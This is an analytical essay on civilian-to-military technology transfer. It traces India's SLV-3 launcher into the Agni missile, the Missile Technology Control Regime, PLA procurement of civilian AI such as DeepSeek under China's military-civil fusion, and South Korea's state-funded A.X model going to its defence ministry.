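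Sarabhai asked again in 1970, after China launched a satellite. American diplomats in Delhi worried that helping India would speed up development of a nuclear delivery system, but also that refusing would send India to other suppliers and leave the United States less able to monitor the programme. In 1973 a State Department official advised against releasing gyroscopes and accelerometers, which are essential for guidance, because India had just announced that it was developing missiles for its armed forces.

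Maharaj's account shows what became of several Indian requests:

| What India wanted | American response | What India did |
|---|---|---|
| Binder chemicals for solid fuel | Export restrictions | Made them at Thumba |
| A 16-ton table for vibration tests | Blocked the American seller | Bought one from a British company |
| Help with a motor test site | Refused | Worked with a French company |
| Gyroscopes for guidance | Refused, even catalogues | Used a French guidance unit on the first flights |

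### How much was American?

Gary Milhollin founded the Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks the spread of weapons technology. In *India's Missiles*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1989, he called the SLV-3's design "virtually identical" to the Scout's. Both rockets were 23 metres long, had four similar solid-fuel stages and could lift 40 kilograms into low orbit. Both also used "open loop" guidance, which keeps a rocket pointing the right way but can't correct it if it drifts off its path. NASA had sent India technical reports on the Scout, whose design was unclassified. According to Milhollin, Kalam then had what he needed and returned to India to build his own rocket.

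Kalam told Maharaj in 2009 that the SLV-3 was "100 percent indigenous". That is hard to accept because Sarabhai said in 1970 that the goal was a launcher "of the Scout type" (quoted in Mistry, 2001, *The Geostrategic Implications of India's Space Program*).

But Milhollin's chronology has problems too. Kalam trained in America before Bhabha asked about the Scout, and Y. J. Rao led the original design, finishing it in October 1971, before Kalam took over the project. Rao would have been a better example for Milhollin's argument. He had a doctorate from the University of Minnesota and had worked in Alabama and at a NASA centre in California on the aerodynamics of re-entry, which matters for a warhead but not for a satellite launcher. Sarabhai interviewed him in Washington in 1966, after Rao saw a notice of space jobs in the Indian embassy's newsletter.

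A published design also leaves out much of what manufacturers need to know. Maharaj concludes that the Indians worked from freely available reports and scaled up their own sounding rockets over fifteen years. They built the first stage in segments, whereas the Scout's was a single casting, and used a French grade of steel they had first worked with when making French sounding rockets under licence. West Germany's aerospace agency tested a model of the stage in a wind tunnel in 1974–75 and trained Indian engineers in composite materials. An Indian engineer working on the upper stages went to Wallops Island in 1971 to look at the Scout's glass-fibre casings, and his team learned more from a piece cut from an American casing.

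Maharaj relies partly on interviews with engineers proud of their work, and Milhollin was arguing for tighter controls, but they disagree less than their language suggests. The rocket's layout was American and came largely from documents that were not secret, while the ability to manufacture it was mostly Indian, with a good deal of European help. The American share was probably the smaller one in the first stage, which was the part later used in a missile.

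### From the space agency to the missile laboratory

Sarabhai kept the space programme apart from military rocketry, partly because he feared that foreign partners would otherwise stop sharing technology. The separation was never complete. Kalam sat on a defence ministry missile panel before he joined the SLV-3 project. In July 1972, a few months after Sarabhai's death and a war with Pakistan, Rao wrote a feasibility study of ballistic missiles that would use the SLV-3's booster. Two years later, Satish Dhawan, the new head of the space agency, told a parliamentary committee that India could make medium-range missiles. Mistry points out that this was five years before the SLV-3's first flight.

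The missile projects of India's own defence laboratories had gone badly. After the SLV-3 reached orbit, the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) recruited Kalam. In July 1983 it began a programme of five missiles under him, with an initial budget of 3.8 billion rupees. Only about a dozen scientists came with him from the space agency, according to Mistry.

Kalam also took the launcher's first stage, which held nine tonnes of solid fuel. He put it under a liquid-fuelled second stage adapted from the Prithvi, a smaller missile that in turn borrowed from a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. According to Milhollin, India had no other solid-fuel booster of that size. Without it, DRDO would have had to develop a large motor itself, which had taken the space agency most of a decade.

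Milhollin also traces the Agni's guidance to a German-Indian project for steering scientific payloads, because that project and India's rocket programme used the same Motorola processor. This evidence is weaker, since the processor was a common commercial chip and India had not described the Agni's guidance system.

Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi called the Agni "an R&D vehicle, not a weapons system", and this was roughly true for a long time. It had flown three times by 1994, and the government then suspended the programme. According to CSIS, a Washington research institute, DRDO later turned the design into a single-stage missile with the same one-metre diameter as the SLV-3's first stage, and the army accepted it into service in 2007.

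India's government wanted this transfer, but the American government did not. Still, it is hard to say India broke its word over the Scout, as its suppliers said it had over the CIRUS reactor. When the United States let Japan have technology from another launcher, the Thor-Delta, it required Japan to promise to use it only for peaceful purposes. The United States refused India a similar deal, so it never obtained a similar promise.

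### The Missile Technology Control Regime

India's 1980 launch was one of several events that alarmed Washington, according to *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994). American export controls had limited effect while buyers could turn to French or West German suppliers. From 1983 the Reagan administration negotiated common rules with Canada, France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and West Germany, and the seven governments announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) on 16 April 1987. Members apply a shared list of controlled items through their own export laws, without a treaty or an inspectorate.

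Category I of the list covers complete rockets that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, along with their stages, engines and guidance systems. Members should almost always refuse to export these, and must never export the factories that make them. Category II covers propellants, materials, instruments and other parts, and each government decides case by case whether to allow their export.

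According to Bowen's *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (1997), officials chose 500 kilograms because they thought a crude nuclear warhead would weigh at least about that much, and 300 kilometres because they considered it a strategic distance in a compact region such as the Middle East. The Arms Control Association's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* instead traces the range to the Soviet Scud missile. The two explanations are compatible. According to Karp's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, the negotiators had given up on stopping Scuds and wrote the rules to avoid confronting them.

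Satellite launchers fall under the same MTCR thresholds as missiles. The United States needed about eighteen months to persuade its partners of this, because the controls threatened legitimate space projects and relations with developing countries. Under its guidelines, the regime is "not designed to impede national space programs" as long as these could not contribute to delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction. That condition is broad, because the MTCR describes launcher technology as "virtually identical" to missile technology. A launcher can exceed the threshold even if it carries only small satellites. The SLV-3 could put only about 40 kilograms into orbit, but the Agni, with the same first stage, could carry a tonne for 1,500 kilometres.

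The United States used to bar launcher sales to most members that joined after the founders, though it exempted India in 2005. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the United States dropped the ban in January 2025.

### Where the regime stopped programmes

Mistry finds that the regime delayed Indian space projects and raised their cost but did not stop any of them. When members refused to sell items such as radiation-hardened circuits or special steel for motor casings, Indian organisations typically took five years to make their own and spent about 10% more. The delays did little harm because the space agency had no rigid deadlines.

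He may have been too optimistic about the cryogenic engine, which burns liquid hydrogen and oxygen and helps to lift heavy communications satellites. In 1991 a Russian company agreed to supply India with engines and the technology to make them. American pressure and sanctions reduced the deal to seven engines, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India Missile Milestones*. Mistry reported in 2001 that India expected to have its own engine by 2003, but it first flew one successfully in 2014. The fuel is a poor choice for missiles because it must stay extremely cold and can't be left in the tanks, so the longest delay affected civilian satellites.

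Other countries gave up more of their missile work than India did. Mistry lists Argentina, Brazil and South Africa among those that curbed theirs under the regime's restrictions and political and economic pressure.

Argentina was developing the Condor II, a rocket with a planned range of 800–1,000 kilometres, and said it was for launching satellites. Many of its suppliers were West European firms, some from countries that belonged to the regime. In 1988 American intelligence revealed a plan to provide Egypt and Iraq with 200 missiles each. The programme ended in 1993. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, attributes this partly to the regime, which impeded the flow of expertise and cash, and partly to the collapse of its foreign funding. Argentina also received computer and nuclear technology from the United States in exchange for ending the programme.

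Brazil joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1995 after winning access to American technical help for its space launcher, according to Karp. The United States would not let South Africa join until it had ended launcher programmes that it could have converted into missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*.

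Argentina depended on foreign firms and money, and lost both, whereas India paid for its own programme, had been training engineers for more than twenty years when the regime began, and had hostile neighbours in China and Pakistan. Karp argues that Argentina, Brazil and South Africa stopped because they wanted better relations with the West and easier trade in advanced technology, and the regime gave them a way to get both. He does not think the technology was beyond them. Argentina and Brazil were also becoming partners instead of rivals.

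It is harder to show that the regime stopped governments that still badly wanted missiles. The best evidence comes from Iraq, Libya and Syria. Mistry says their development efforts failed in the decade after 1987, though a war and United Nations inspectors caused much of Iraq's failure. In 1998, North Korea, Pakistan and Iran all tested missiles with ranges of 1,000 kilometres or more. In a later article, *Beyond the MTCR*, Mistry (2003) concludes that the regime may weaken a state's determination for a time but cannot prevent it from eventually building missiles.

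### How often launchers become missiles

Michael Elleman and Mark Fitzpatrick, in a report on Iran's rockets covered by SpaceWatch.Global, say that no country has converted a satellite launcher into a long-range ballistic missile. Tytti Erästö of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) says the same in an article carried by Small Wars Journal, and adds that countries have converted missiles into satellite launchers many times. The Scout launcher, for example, used lower stages taken from American missiles.

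The Agni falls just outside this generalisation. India reused one stage rather than a whole launcher, and the missile's range was well below the 3,000-kilometre threshold for long-range missiles used in *Long-Range Ballistic Missile Development* (Thielmann, 2012). It is still a nuclear-capable missile whose main motor came from a civilian programme.

Such reuse is rare mostly for practical reasons. An army wants a missile that it can hide, move and fire quickly, while a space agency can spend days preparing a large rocket on a fixed pad. Elleman and Fitzpatrick add that the upper-stage engines on Iran's launchers suit the path to orbit but not the higher path of a ballistic missile. A warhead also has to survive re-entry, and one aim of the 1989 Agni test was to try out a heat shield. The SLV-3's first stage was unusually easy to reuse because it was fairly small and its solid fuel could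 stay in the motor.

India's later launchers were more powerful but less useful to the armed forces. According to Mistry, a missile built from the first two stages of the Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle (PSLV, first flown in 1993) would weigh some 170 tonnes, while most missiles of similar capability weigh less than 100. Extra boosters strapped to its sides would also make it hard to carry on a lorry or train. American intelligence estimated in 1995 that turning a launcher into an intercontinental missile would be roughly as hard as developing one from scratch, but in 2001 it estimated that India could convert the PSLV in a year or two. India developed larger versions of the Agni instead.

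Counting whole launchers may therefore be a mistake. SIPRI (2024) notes that launchers of all sizes share many technologies and major components with missiles, and India reused a component rather than a whole launcher.

### After the training

The MTCR (2024) annex covers hardware and "technical assistance", which includes training, but exempts information in the public domain and basic scientific research. Even if these rules had existed in the 1960s, they would probably have allowed the unclassified Scout reports, a doctorate in aerodynamics and a few months' training with small sounding rockets.

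After the trainees returned home, they often learned to make the parts they were refused. In 1971 the head of Thumba's propellant plant toured American rocket companies and asked for a steady supply of fuel binder. When export restrictions interfered, he produced it at Thumba. By 2012 Thielmann judged that most of India's missile advances came from its own development work.

Export laws did not apply to Kalam's move to DRDO because he was moving within the Indian government. The only barrier was India's own separation of its space and defence programmes. Sarabhai had maintained that separation partly to keep receiving foreign help, but by 1983 India needed much less of that help to build a rocket of this size.

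## China's military-civil fusion in AI

China's leaders want civilian and military AI to strengthen each other. Under their policy of military-civil fusion, civilian firms, universities and technology are supposed to serve the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and defence technology is supposed to reach civilians in return. Most opponents of this transfer are in foreign countries whose chips and research partnerships have helped Chinese AI.

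China's earlier policy was mainly to use military industry for civilian purposes. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods, partly to help the economy and partly to make the arms makers more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence policy. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) trace this history in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They say the policy is meant to let the PLA draw on the whole economy's technology and to have civilian firms compete with a state-owned defence industry that has long been inefficient.

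Xi set up a Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission in 2017 to advance the policy, but ministries, local governments and the PLA's purchasing offices carry out most of it. Officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public. IDSA, an Indian defence institute, says in *China Pursues 'National Strategic Integration' for its Centenary Goals* that "National Strategic Integration" is its successor. McFaul and colleagues don't know why the old term became less common, but they see no change in the policy's goals.

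### From the 2017 AI plan to AI Plus

China's national AI plan of July 2017 included military use. It called for open-source software platforms, AI supercomputing centres, and support systems for drones and self-driving vehicles, all with "military-civilian sharing and joint use", according to DigiChina's translation, *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017). Military and civilian innovation resources were to be "constructed together and shared", according to The Diplomat's *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017). Cities followed with their own plans, and Tianjin drafted one for fusion in "intelligent technology" partly to meet the national plan's requirements, according to CSET's *Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects in Intelligent Technology*.

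AI Plus, which the State Council (China's cabinet) launched in August 2025, is much closer to a pure adoption programme. Its founding document, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It aims for more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Defence is not among the six fields. The closest reference to it is a phrase about using AI in "maintaining and shaping national security", in a passage mostly about workplace safety, disasters and policing.

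AI Plus could still help the PLA because it supports what any user of AI needs: domestic chips, a national computing network, training data, skilled people and open-source models. It also encourages universities to give course credit for open-source work. Nobody has yet traced a military system to AI Plus funding, and the best data on PLA contracts cover 2023 and 2024, before the initiative began.

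The current five-year plan, released on 13 March 2026, covers civilian AI and defence in separate chapters. The civilian chapters continue AI Plus and promise more computing power, with the state buying and renting some of it. In EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, Chapter 55 calls for "unmanned, intelligent combat forces". Under Chapter 56, military and civilian planners are to share resources, align their technical standards and improve the channel by which the armed forces adopt advanced civilian technology. The chapter also requires all major infrastructure to meet defence requirements, which could apply to large data centres, though it doesn't mention them.

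Much of this repeats earlier plans. Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* identifies some new elements, including "green channels" for spin-on, meant to speed up particular kinds of civilian participation in military programmes, and a process for the armed forces to submit their requirements to civilian planners.

### What a firm gets from selling to the PLA

The PLA advertises for suppliers on an online procurement platform that carries about 25,000 notices a day, according to Cheung and Lau's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025), from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. McFaul and colleagues explain that a firm that does well on a small open contract may gain access to invitation-only contracts, where margins are higher than in the crowded civilian market. Registered military suppliers also receive subsidies, some prestige and,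 according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, tax incentives.

Local governments invest too. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016, soon received large investments from the governments of Fujian and Guangxi. It later sold the PLA Rocket Force a medium-sized combat drone, the TB-001, which has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe this as one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete military system.

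Tengden has been cited as a model of successful military-civil fusion, but its founder had been a deputy director of a state aircraft-design institute, where he helped design two fighters. Some of the expertise that this nominally civilian company sold to the armed forces therefore came originally from the defence industry.

### Who won the contracts

An earlier CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), examined nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020. McFaul and colleagues assembled 2,857 award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They selected the notices with keyword searches and a language model, and a person decided whenever the two disagreed. They counted a notice as AI-related if it supported the development or use of AI-enabled or autonomous technology, which includes drones, virtual-reality trainers and data collection as well as language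 models.

Of the 3,789 organisations that appear as bidders, 1,560 won at least one contract. The study examines closely only the 338 that won two or more, and sorts them into three types: state-owned enterprises, which report state ownership; research institutions, which are usually universities or institutes; and "nontraditional vendors", which are companies that do not report state ownership.

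| Type of repeat winner | Organisations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

The 410 is an estimate from the state firms' total value, their average and the share of their contracts that gave no price.

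Private vendors make up 72% of the repeat winners, yet eleven of the top fifteen are state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. The private firms are numerous but small, and won about three contracts each, while the state firms won about ten. The largest state winner, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), won 90. It has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries, and McFaul and colleagues credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent whenever the subsidiary named a parent. Only one private vendor, iFlytek Digital, won twenty or more.

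The state firms also won the larger contracts, taking about 63% of the disclosed money that went to repeat winners, compared with 26% for private vendors. Charles Sun therefore overstates the role of private firms when he writes in *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) that they "are doing most of the delivering". His claim fits the number of firms, and perhaps the DeepSeek contracts, but not the disclosed spending.

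The contracts themselves range from office software to parts of weapon systems:

| Winner | Type | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering, part of CETC | State-owned | A $5.1 million system for gathering and using large amounts of data |
| Rainbow UAV Technology | State-owned | A way to measure how well the sensors on a Rainbow-4 drone perform |
| Harbin Engineering University | Research | A model for reassigning missions within a swarm of underwater drones |
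| Tsinghua University | Research | Software that generates virtual targets to test drones |
| iFlytek Digital | Private | Speech processing and translation |
| PIESAT, a satellite-data company | Private | A $222,000 simulator for drone training |

Some vendors in the private column are not clearly private. iFlytek Digital belonged to the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and its new owners were iFlytek executives. iFlytek has links to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. McFaul and colleagues expect that many of their nontraditional vendors have informal or hidden ties to the state, so 72% is probably an upper limit on the private share of repeat winners. They did not classify the 1,222 organisations that won a single contract.

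McFaul and colleagues' evidence that private firms compete on equal terms is weaker than it looks. Private vendors won 61% of the contracts they bid for, about the same as research institutions (61%) and state firms (63%). But the notices list only the three most competitive bidders, so many losing bids are missing from the data, as McFaul and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison also covers only organisations that had won at least twice, which excludes private firms that bid repeatedly and won nothing.

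The notices are public, so they exclude classified purchases, and about a quarter give no price. The study therefore almost certainly understates what the PLA buys, and the contracts it covers may not be typical. An award also does not show that the product worked or that any unit used it.

The PLA published 1,039 of these notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about 20%, although the study gives it as 16%. The disclosed value rose by 12.5%. Two years of data are too few to separate a trend from ordinary variation in what the PLA chooses to publish.

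### DeepSeek in the tenders

Civilian AI models can reach an army quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek's open-weight models became famous in early 2025, and by March the PLA had begun using them in non-combat roles and was exploring combat uses, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025). That year, a senior designer of Chinese fighter jets said his team was using DeepSeek in its research.

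Cheung and Lau found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period in 2025 that specified tools built on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. Taipei Times (2025) reported that Cheung had analysed several hundred tenders in all.

Reuters did its own search, which The Jerusalem Post reported in October 2025. It found a dozen tenders from that year that indicated use of DeepSeek and only one that referred to Qwen, Alibaba's rival model. Reuters could not verify all of the tenders that Jamestown had seen. The two searches gave similar results, but dozens of documents are very few on a platform that carries 25,000 notices a day.

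Reuters also found more ambitious projects. The state arms maker Norinco unveiled a vehicle that it said was powered by DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support work by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Beihang University filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help drone swarms deal with small, slow, low-flying targets. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they thought would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not confirm the claim, and speed alone doesn't show whether the assessments were good. Reuters also could not establish whether all the products it read about had been built.

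Experts at a PLA army academy judged DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small drones. The alternative, V3, reasoned less deeply and sometimes gave dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other military researchers complained of uneven response times and tests on samples too small to prove much. They were all discussing 2025 models, and later ones may well do better.

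A Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek and paid for its early models, whereas Sarvam relied on government-supplied computing power. The PLA's use of DeepSeek's models is therefore spin-on, but poor evidence that a state adoption programme produced something for the military. Anyone can download the models, so the PLA needed no fusion policy to get them. Foreign open-weight models can also be downloaded, and Recorded Future, in *Artificial Eyes*, thinks it very likely that Chinese developers have built military intelligence tools on Meta's. The PLA's contracts mostly pay for adapting a model by connecting it to military data and installing it on suitable computers.

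In February 2026 the PLA banned Shanxi 100 Trust, a 266-person firm in China's coal country, from military procurement for a year because it had submitted falsified bidding documents. The firm had clearance for classified projects and had won some of the largest DeepSeek contracts. Sun concludes from the case that contract counts are a poor measure of capability. He suggests watching for repeat awards, defence-related hiring and verified deliveries.

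### What the PLA asks for

Award notices reveal little about what the buyer wanted, so CSET studied the requests for proposals that precede them. Its report, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), draws on more than 9,000 unclassified AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 and concentrates on command, intelligence, surveillance, cyber and targeting.

Researchers found PLA requests for systems that would help commanders choose targets, predict social unrest from news and social media, detect American ships and submarines, recognise people by their faces or gait, and make or detect deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The researchers write that decision-support tools matter especially to the PLA because it sees them as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps.

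Most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapon system. Probasco and colleagues interpret this as a sign of experimentation and rapid prototyping. They also think the PLA described its needs so openly to reach commercial firms that had never worked for it. A request is weaker evidence than an award because it shows only what the buyer hoped to get. The requests are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually, so other researchers can't easily check the study's interpretation.

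In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe later requests for specific civilian products, including DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs and models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui asked for a cyber training range that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". In August one unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and comparing images. Another request was for a DeepSeek model to support propaganda and "psychological attack".

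The two researchers argue for tighter American chip controls, which gives them a reason to choose striking examples. They concede that the documents don't support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. But the examples show that some units want commercial Chinese models for operations as well as paperwork.

### The Seven Sons and their graduates

Seven public universities, known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence", have worked closely with the PLA for decades. They are Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees them, whereas the Ministry of Education supervises many civilian universities.

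All seven universities appear in the CSET data, with 114 contracts between them. Northwestern Polytechnical won 33, including one for almost $700,000 to design and verify an algorithm. These contracts are stronger evidence of the old defence system's strength than of fusion, because the universities would have worked for the PLA under any policy.

Contracts won by civilian universities are better evidence of military-civil fusion. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won fifteen and Tsinghua seven, and both already had agreements with defence companies. East China Normal University won five and Nankai University three, although the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) had rated both "low risk" in its tracker of Chinese universities' defence ties. One of East China Normal's contracts was for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. Of the 51 universities with at least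 two contracts, ASPI had rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and had not listed the other eight.

Contracts do not show where students go to work, which may matter more in the long run. Defence companies have long recruited from the Seven Sons, but there is little public evidence about the careers of the universities' recent AI graduates. Even ASPI's tracker dates from November 2019, and the institute announced only in August 2025 that it would update it. Employment figures from that period would be a poor guide to the present, because a Beihang graduate can now choose among AI companies that barely existed then, and may prefer their pay to that of a state missile maker.

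Up-to-date figures on where graduates work would also be hard to interpret, because a graduate at a technology company such as iFlytek Digital may be working on a PLA contract. If fusion works as intended, the share of graduates who join defence groups could fall while more graduates do military work.

### Slogan or system?

Some of the best evidence for doubting that the policy works comes from China's own armed forces. In 2019 PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, warned that civilian participation was slow or even stalling in some regions. In 2025 officials were still trying to simplify the certificates that private firms need. Tang sees the new green channels as a sign of the same problem, since a working system would not need an exceptional route. He adds that recent purges in the PLA's Equipment Development Department have not solved it. Xi's government has pressed for fusion for well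 over a decade, but McFaul and colleagues still find that private firms face high barriers and state firms are protected, above all in major weapons.

Procurement records support the sceptics on weapons, but not on software and small drones. At least 243 companies with no declared state owner won repeat business in two years, which would be hard to explain if the military market were closed to such companies. However, their typical contract was small, and Tengden's combat drone remains unusual.

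Secrecy is another obstacle, because companies can't offer to solve problems they aren't allowed to know about. The PLA has partly dealt with this by publishing requests that Probasco and colleagues call "strikingly explicit". But secrecy also means that the sceptics' evidence leaves out any classified work by private firms, of the kind 100 Trust's clearance would have allowed.

The PLA may not want to buy much AI. The notices that gave a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, around a thousandth of the total spending of armed forces that spend several hundred billion dollars a year. Even if the missing prices and classified contracts multiplied that figure by ten, AI would still make up only about 1% of spending.

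Spending is a poor measure of software's value, though. A unit may need only a few hundred thousand dollars to adapt a free model, and contracts with a listed price in the CSET data averaged about $256,000. Lack of military data, which civilian companies can't supply, may hold the PLA back more than lack of money. According to The Decoder's summary of CSET's work, the PLA has little combat experience and lacks many of the datasets it needs, such as the electromagnetic signatures of different radars.

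It is much harder to show that the policy caused the participation. Two-thirds of the private vendors started after 2010, and 73 of them between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was promoting fusion. Those were also boom years for Chinese technology companies in general. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether fusion is responsible. The 2020 contracts in CSET's earlier study can't settle the question either, because they were selected differently and both sets of contracts date from after the policy began.

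Companies would probably have sold AI to the PLA without a fusion commission, since armies are good customers and the models are often free. The policy more likely helped by providing subsidies and clearances and by showing universities and firms that military work is welcome. State groups have so far won almost all large weapons contracts, so a harder test of the green channels will be whether private firms start to win them.

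## South Korea's state-funded AI model in defence

Nobody has traced a Chinese military system to AI Plus money, but South Korea's government has announced that a model from its civilian AI programme is going to the armed forces. On 14 May 2026 SK Telecom, one of the country's largest telecom operators, agreed to adapt a language model for the defence ministry. The company had developed the model for a science ministry contest, and the chips for the adaptation also came from a science ministry scheme.

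### The contest

The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project in 2025. Sovereign AI means models, companies and computing power that a state funds to depend less on foreign suppliers. The project aims to produce Korean models that can rival the leading American and Chinese ones. It began with five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026 and later admitted a start-up, Motif Technologies.

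The government never presented its AI policy as purely civilian. Its plan for 2026–2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), treats a world-class Korean model as the basis of AI for everyone but also makes defence one of twelve strategic areas. The defence ministry is responsible for 23 of the plan's 326 recommendations. The plan says the armed forces need a much faster way to buy AI, because AI changes every three to six months while weapons take ten years or more to procure.

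The state supports the teams mainly with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips used to train AI models. It provided around 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the first half of 2026 and promised about 1,000 for the second half. Officials valued the second-half support at about 40 billion won a team, or 120 billion won in all, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*.

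The plan also recommends that the health ministry work out, by a set deadline, how the national model's developers could use training data from the ministry's health-data platform. This does not prove that anyone has trained on patients' records. If developers do, data that people gave to their doctors will help shape a model that soldiers use.

On 18 August 2026 the science ministry advanced LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage to the third round and eliminated Motif. It withheld the full scores until Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) lists them.

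| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif's model ranked tenth on one international index, the highest of any model from outside the United States and China. The user assessment appears to have decided the result, although Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, said that no single category had. Without that assessment, Motif would have come second, a tenth of a point behind Upstage, and LG would have been eliminated.

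A contest decided by usefulness gives teams a reason to find customers, including military ones. SK Telecom entered the second round with trials in manufacturing, defence and biotechnology, as 이 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] SKT, 몸집·현장력 갖췄다…'모두의 AI' 출사표*, reported. The published scores don't show whether the defence work earned the company any points.

The ministry will choose the final two teams in early 2027, according to *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정* (박, 2026). In August, the ministry had not decided whether to continue the project after that.

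### How the model reached the defence ministry

The first formal step came on 3 December 2025, when the science, defence, industry and small-business ministries agreed to use the project's models in defence and industry. According to Asia Business Daily's *Government Ministries Join Forces to Accelerate AI Transformation*, they promised to identify what AI the armed forces need and to give developers opportunities to test it and access to defence research facilities. They also promised to train AI specialists and extend AI from defence to manufacturing, a form of spin-off. The science ministry had not yet eliminated any teams, so the government committed to military use before it knew whose model would be used.

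SK Telecom's memorandum of May 2026 was the project's first application to defence. According to w.media's *South Korea’s Defense Ministry signs MoU with SK Telecom* (2026), the company signed it with the defence ministry, while DigitalToday reports that the science ministry also signed. The difference hardly matters in practice, because a science ministry official publicly promised government GPUs for the work.

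The memorandum covers three things:

- SK Telecom and the defence ministry will develop and test AI models for defence.
- They will collect and use publicly available defence data.
- They will use GPUs from the science ministry's National AI Project.

The science ministry selected the defence ministry's model as one of the national projects that receive government GPUs. The defence ministry was then to pass its allocation to SK Telecom in the second quarter of 2026, in addition to the GPUs the company receives as a contestant. A civilian ministry therefore knowingly and publicly allocated computing power to a military model, whereas India used its Canadian reactor against Canada's wishes.

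The model was A.X K1, SK Telecom's first-round entry, which has 519 billion parameters, about five times as many as Sarvam's model in India. According to Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom and Ministry of National Defense Introduce National AI Model*, SK Telecom plans to shrink A.X K1 and its successor, A.X K2, train them further on defence data, and deliver versions suited to military systems.

SK Telecom had given the defence ministry three quantised versions of A.X K1 by August, according to *SKT 독파모 개발 총괄 "A.X K2, 일하는 AI로 무게중심 옮겨"* (안, 2026). Quantised versions store a model's parameters less precisely so that it needs less memory. The company also intends to supply A.X K2, which has 688 billion parameters but activates 33 billion at a time.

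The defence ministry could have obtained A.X K2 without a memorandum, because SK Telecom has put the model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, as Telecompaper's *SKT releases 688 Bn-parameter AI model for industrial and consumer use* reports. *SKT, 'A.X K2' 경량화 모델 무료 배포…"AI 생태계 활성화 기여 목적"* (서, 2026) reports that the company also offers a free version that permits commercial use and runs on four B200 chips instead of eight. The memorandum mainly gives the ministry the company's help in adapting the model, similar to the help India's armed forces get from Sarvam.

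Foreign armies can also download A.X K2. South Korea's government wants its own forces to benefit from the model, but presumably not North Korea's, and the memorandum does nothing to prevent North Korea from using it.

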